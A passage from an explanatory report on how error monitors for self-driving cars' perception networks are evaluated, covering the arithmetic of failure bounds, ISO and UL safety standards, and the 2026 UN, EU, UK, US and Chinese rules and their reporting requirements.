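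The advantage lies in the arithmetic. If B is perfect, the system is safe even when A fails. If B is imperfect, engineers can assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in a paper on how likely such two-channel systems are to fail, describe this product as a conservative bound. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels is wrong because low sun might make both fail at once. Whether B is perfect does not depend on the weather, so A's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and engineers think there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 20,000. Calculating this bound does not require any recorded failures of B.

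The weak point is the 5%, which is a judgement about the quality of an analysis, not a measured rate. If the doubt were 50%, the bound would be 1 in 2,000, the same as for the learned monitor in the low-sun example.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) pursue verifiable collision avoidance for automated vehicles with faulty obstacle detection in *Perception Simplex*. A simple channel for this purpose could ignore object classes and check only whether lidar points rise above the road within the car's braking distance. Engineers can calculate what such a check can detect. If the laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 28 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so an upright object 84 centimetres tall blocks at least three of them. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network. Paterson and colleagues note that formal proofs do not yet scale to many industrial networks, and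 that proofs about small changes to an image can lose their connection to what the image means.

Supporters of learned monitors can reply that a channel is perfect only relative to its specification. Engineers can specify "an object at least 84 centimetres tall", but Henriksson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like in an image. A channel that detects objects without classifying them may brake for steam or a plastic bag. It may also miss a child lying on the road, or a dark coat that reflects too little laser light, and still meet its specification.

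It also reacts only to what is already in the way. In Tempe, the woman began to enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for a simple lane check to stop the car under Uber's braking limits. A monitor that detected the changing labels could have reacted earlier, though nobody could have proved in advance that it would.

A safety case can combine the two approaches, claiming credit for the simple channel on obstacles that fit its specification and for the learned monitor on errors such as a wrong label on a person who is still at the kerb. But the evidence for the learned monitor must then come from failures that the simple channel misses. These are rarer than the network's failures as a whole, so collecting the 300 needed for a 1% claim takes even longer.

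## What standards and regulators ask of a monitor

Industry standards and national laws describe the kind of evidence a company needs. As far as the public texts and summaries show, none sets a maximum miss rate for a perception monitor or requires an error estimate for every pixel. Manufacturers propose their own limits, much as SMIRK's developers did for missed pedestrians and false positives, and who judges those limits depends on the country.

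The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though a regulator or court may treat them as a measure of good practice.

### One wrong label, two possible causes

Suppose a segmentation network labels a pedestrian as road and the car drives on. Which standard applies depends on why the label was wrong.

ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. It applies, for example, if a damaged memory chip changes one of the network's weights, or if a programming error swaps the red and blue channels of the camera image. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

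For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 has a target that resembles a monitor's catch rate. Let λ be the total rate of faults in the safety-related hardware, and λ_u the rate of faults that could directly cause the hazard and escape every safety mechanism. The single-point fault metric is

M = 1 − λ_u / λ

At level D, the target is at least 99%. If the hardware has 2,000 faults per billion hours, no more than 20 of them may be dangerous and uncovered. Engineers can estimate the percentage because chips fail in a limited number of known ways, such as a bit stuck at zero, and tests can reproduce them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a network can misclassify what it sees, such as confusing a coat with asphalt.

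ISO 21448 is the relevant standard when the hardware and software work as designed but the network is not good enough, which is the case for most segmentation errors. The standard dates from 2022 and deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". A circumstance that exposes a weakness, such as low sun or a dark coat against a wet road, is a triggering condition. Developers look for these conditions, estimate the risk in each and improve the design until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. They also have to argue that dangerous situations they have not discovered are rare enough.

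A monitor would be one such improvement. For low sun, the developers would need to show how many of the overlooked pedestrians it detects and whether the fallback starts in time. They would also need to assess false alarms, because unnecessary braking is a hazard too. An AUROC averaged over all Cityscapes pixels would be poor evidence, because it does not separate low sun from other conditions or pedestrians from façades.

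The monitor itself can fail in both ways. ISO 26262 applies if a software bug stops it from running, and ISO 21448 applies if it runs correctly but gives the overlooked pedestrian a low risk score.

### Standards for AI and for automated driving

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two older standards to components that use AI. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" as well as by faults, so the pedestrian labelled as road is within its scope whatever the cause. Its stated purpose is to help developers build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". ISO says the document does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it probably contains no rule about pixel-level error maps.

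The full text of the ISO document costs 227 Swiss francs, but the contents list of an August 2024 draft is public. It includes a clause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" and another with examples of architectural measures. A developer who relied on a monitor would therefore be expected to justify the chosen metric and threshold. The AUPR-Error tables in most research papers do not provide that justification. The document may soon change, since ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026.

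"Monitoring" has two meanings that readers of these standards can easily confuse. *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, a trade-press article from All About Industries, reports that clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 mandates continuous safety monitoring during operation, by which it means collecting field data, detecting anomalies and managing software updates. That work takes place across a fleet over weeks or months. An error monitor instead checks the current image in the car, and a company could do either kind of monitoring well without the other.

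ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems at the levels of automation where a person need not watch the road. In a whole system, a wrong label matters because of its effect on what the car does next. Evidence about the monitor would therefore have to include the fallback it triggers, how long this takes, and what happens if the monitor stops working. Like ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the document is behind a paywall.

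UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and free to read online, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It consists largely of topics that a safety case must address, and it sets no pass mark. The company must attach safety performance indicators to its claims. These are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim still holds. An independent assessor must also examine the safety case.

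An indicator for the monitor could use errors that become apparent later in the drive. If the network labels an area as road from 40 metres away and as a person from 20, the first label was probably wrong, and the company can check whether the monitor flagged it. The share of such cases that the monitor did not flag gives an estimate of its miss rate without any human labelling. This estimate would still leave out pedestrians the network never recognised at any distance.

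| Document | When it applies to a pedestrian labelled as road | Evidence it would call for about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A hardware or software fault caused the label | Proof that the monitor works as specified and that safety mechanisms cover enough hardware faults |
| ISO 21448 | Everything worked as designed, but the network was not good enough | Missed errors and false alarms under each known triggering condition |
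| ISO/PAS 8800 | The network uses machine learning, whatever the cause | Justified metrics and thresholds, suitable data, checks in the field |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The car was driving itself | Tests of the monitor together with the fallback |
| UL 4600 | Nobody was supervising the car | A claim about the monitor, indicators that test it in use, and an independent assessment |

The right-hand column shows how each document's general approach would apply to a monitor. A company could also satisfy these standards without a perception monitor if it showed that the network and the other sensors were good enough.

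### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. They exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that governments, including those of the United States and China, can write into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals.

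Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected delay as about one month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

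Manufacturers will have to operate an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle and report on its performance after deployment. Japan's representative explained at a UN session in March that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

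The requirement closest to perception is that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The law firm Sidley Austin quotes it in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, and notes that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no particular technology. A car that treats a pedestrian as road does not meet this requirement, whether or not it has a monitor.

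The requirement that a system recognize its own limits applies more clearly to faults than to wrong labels. The rules divide driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, describes a failure situation as one in which a system fault, such as a broken sensor or computer, impairs the system's ability to drive. On that reading, a network that misses a pedestrian while running without a fault is not in a failure situation, and the provisions on responding to failures would not apply.

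Under the rules, a car that cannot continue should also reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and a failed handover to a person among the reasons for entering this condition. An alarm from a perception monitor does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A manufacturer could choose to define low sun as outside the operational design domain and use the monitor to detect it.

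An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, is more specific about poor visibility. It has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It requires the manufacturer to declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, and it requires the system to have strategies for conditions that shorten that range, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The system must therefore recognise when its range has shrunk, but the regulation sets no limit on how often it may fail to do so.

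Neither of the new UN rules would have covered the Tesla system that NHTSA is investigating, because a driver has to supervise that system. UN rules on driver assistance make the driver responsible at all times (EUR-Lex).

### What reporting would reveal about a monitor

Reports from cars in use could show whether a monitor works as well as claimed in its safety case, but much depends on which events companies must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which companies would report "deviations, degradations, or performance limitations" that affect driving within the declared domain and present an unreasonable risk. A network's regular failure to detect pedestrians in dark coats would seem to qualify. But the proposal would also delete an explicit reference to reduced safety margins, which might have covered near misses.

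A company can only report the errors it discovers. If a car mislabels a pedestrian but passes without contact, and neither the monitor nor any other sensor detects the error, the company has nothing to report. A better monitor could therefore make a company's record look worse, because it would reveal errors that go undetected in a competitor's cars. Regulators who compared raw counts of reports would penalise the company with the better monitor.

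The European Commission has tested indicators that can be measured without a crash. Its researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers to measure how well simple quantities distinguish crashes from normal driving. The area under the curve was 0.883 for the distance to the object ahead and 0.832 for the time to collision (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An automated car that calculated these indicators from its own perception would record no distance to a pedestrian it overlooked, so it could pass very close to that pedestrian and log nothing unusual.

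Even the response to an alarm may go unreported. In April, the engineering association SAE commented on the rule for reporting a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE reads the rule as requiring no report if the car stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a false alarm that stopped a car in a motorway lane might go unreported under this rule unless it led to a crash.

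### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They require the system to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain and respond to its own malfunctions. According to the recitals, performance requirements and tests are not enough for systems this complex, so the manufacturer must also supply documentation showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks".

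The 2022 regulation gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, and the regulation does not divide it among the network, the monitor and the fallback.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) recommended that the EU vote for the new UN rules. The EU adopts UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation, so manufacturers may eventually be able to choose between the UN rules and the EU's own.

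In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally without human monitoring. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", and it planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act sets no numerical requirement for perception or monitors. In some circumstances, it is an offence under the Act for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information. This could apply to a manufacturer that knew its monitor missed far more errors than its application stated.

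### The United States and China

The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if a defect appears later. The UN rules do not change this by themselves, because each country in the treaty decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text, and explains in writing if it cannot (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

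NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a public comment period that runs for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, including safety cases, system capabilities, testing and data monitoring. The agency also collects crash reports and has asked to continue for three more years. NHTSA says it has streamlined the reporting requirements to reduce the burden on companies.

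Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so a maximum miss rate would suit them better than a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. But someone would first have to define the test, including which errors count, in what weather and at what distance.

China is writing a national regulation that builds on the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group in January that the regulation has "additional and more detailed provisions". These could include thresholds for perception, but the session report mentions none.

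### Who decides what is enough

Under Regulation 185 and the EU rules, a national approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United Kingdom, the government authorises each type of vehicle. In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether the vehicle is ready for sale, and the regulator, NHTSA, usually sees the evidence only if something goes wrong. For example, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monitor's error counts after nine crashes.

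The manufacturer can derive a limit for the monitor from a target for the vehicle. Suppose the target is the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The car meets one pedestrian an hour who would be in danger if overlooked, and half of the overlooked pedestrians die unless the monitor raises an alarm. The fallback always works, and there are no other hazards. With e for the share of pedestrians whom the network overlooks, the monitor may miss at most

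m = 10⁻⁷ / (e × 0.5)

The third column of the table shows how many independent failures the monitor must catch, without missing any, to support this limit with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for the earlier 1% claim.

| Pedestrians the network overlooks | Largest acceptable miss rate of the monitor | Failures needed, all caught | Encounters needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
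| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 149 | 14.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% | 14 | 14 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | No monitor needed | – | – |

A single regulatory limit of 2% would be too strict for the car in the second row, and it would force the car in the third row to add a monitor that has no benefit under these assumptions. A better network also does not reduce the testing much. Less has to be proved about the monitor, but the network's failures take longer to collect, so the first two cars both need about 14 million encounters. In practice, the target has to cover every hazard, which makes the limits stricter.

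### Arguments for and against flexible rules

A monitor's miss rate depends on the network, which is a good reason not to write one into law. A limit on missed pixels would be worse, because a monitor could meet it and still miss an entire pedestrian. A requirement for pixel-level error estimates would also not suit every design. Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Such a car may have no segmentation map, so the requirement would force its developers to add one or would be meaningless. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomes the "technology neutral" approach and expects it to prevent fragmented national rules.

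In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed extending the flexibility further by having manufacturers run an AI management system that covers data, development, testing and changes. They would then not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update, so they could correct perception errors quickly. But the old monitor may no longer suit a retrained network, so audits of a company's procedures would help only if those procedures include measuring the monitor's performance again after every update.

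Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but doubts they are sufficient. It told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver needs objective criteria, and that without independent review safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would examine the perception component, but a car could pass it in clear weather even if it had no way to detect that fog had blinded it.

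The United Kingdom found that some requirements in the new UN text, Regulation 185, have no matching provision for assessing them, which makes review harder. British officials have considered letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the car, but they list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Withheld information would also make it harder for a carmaker to add its own monitor to a system it bought.

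Regulators could require every manufacturer that claims credit for a monitor to disclose its missed errors and false alarms, without setting a limit on either. Manufacturers would report these at the threshold used on the road, separately for pedestrians and for conditions such as low sun and fog. NHTSA's questions to Tesla come close to this, but they apply to one company and followed the crashes. Consumer Reports has suggested that crash reports state the miles driven and whether the system had asked for help or begun a safe stop. The record of help requests and safe stops would show whether any alarm preceded the crash, and the mileage would allow comparison of crash rates. Estimating false alarms would also require a count of alarms on uneventful drives.

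The UN group has time to consider such a requirement. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with the final drafts due by January 2029.
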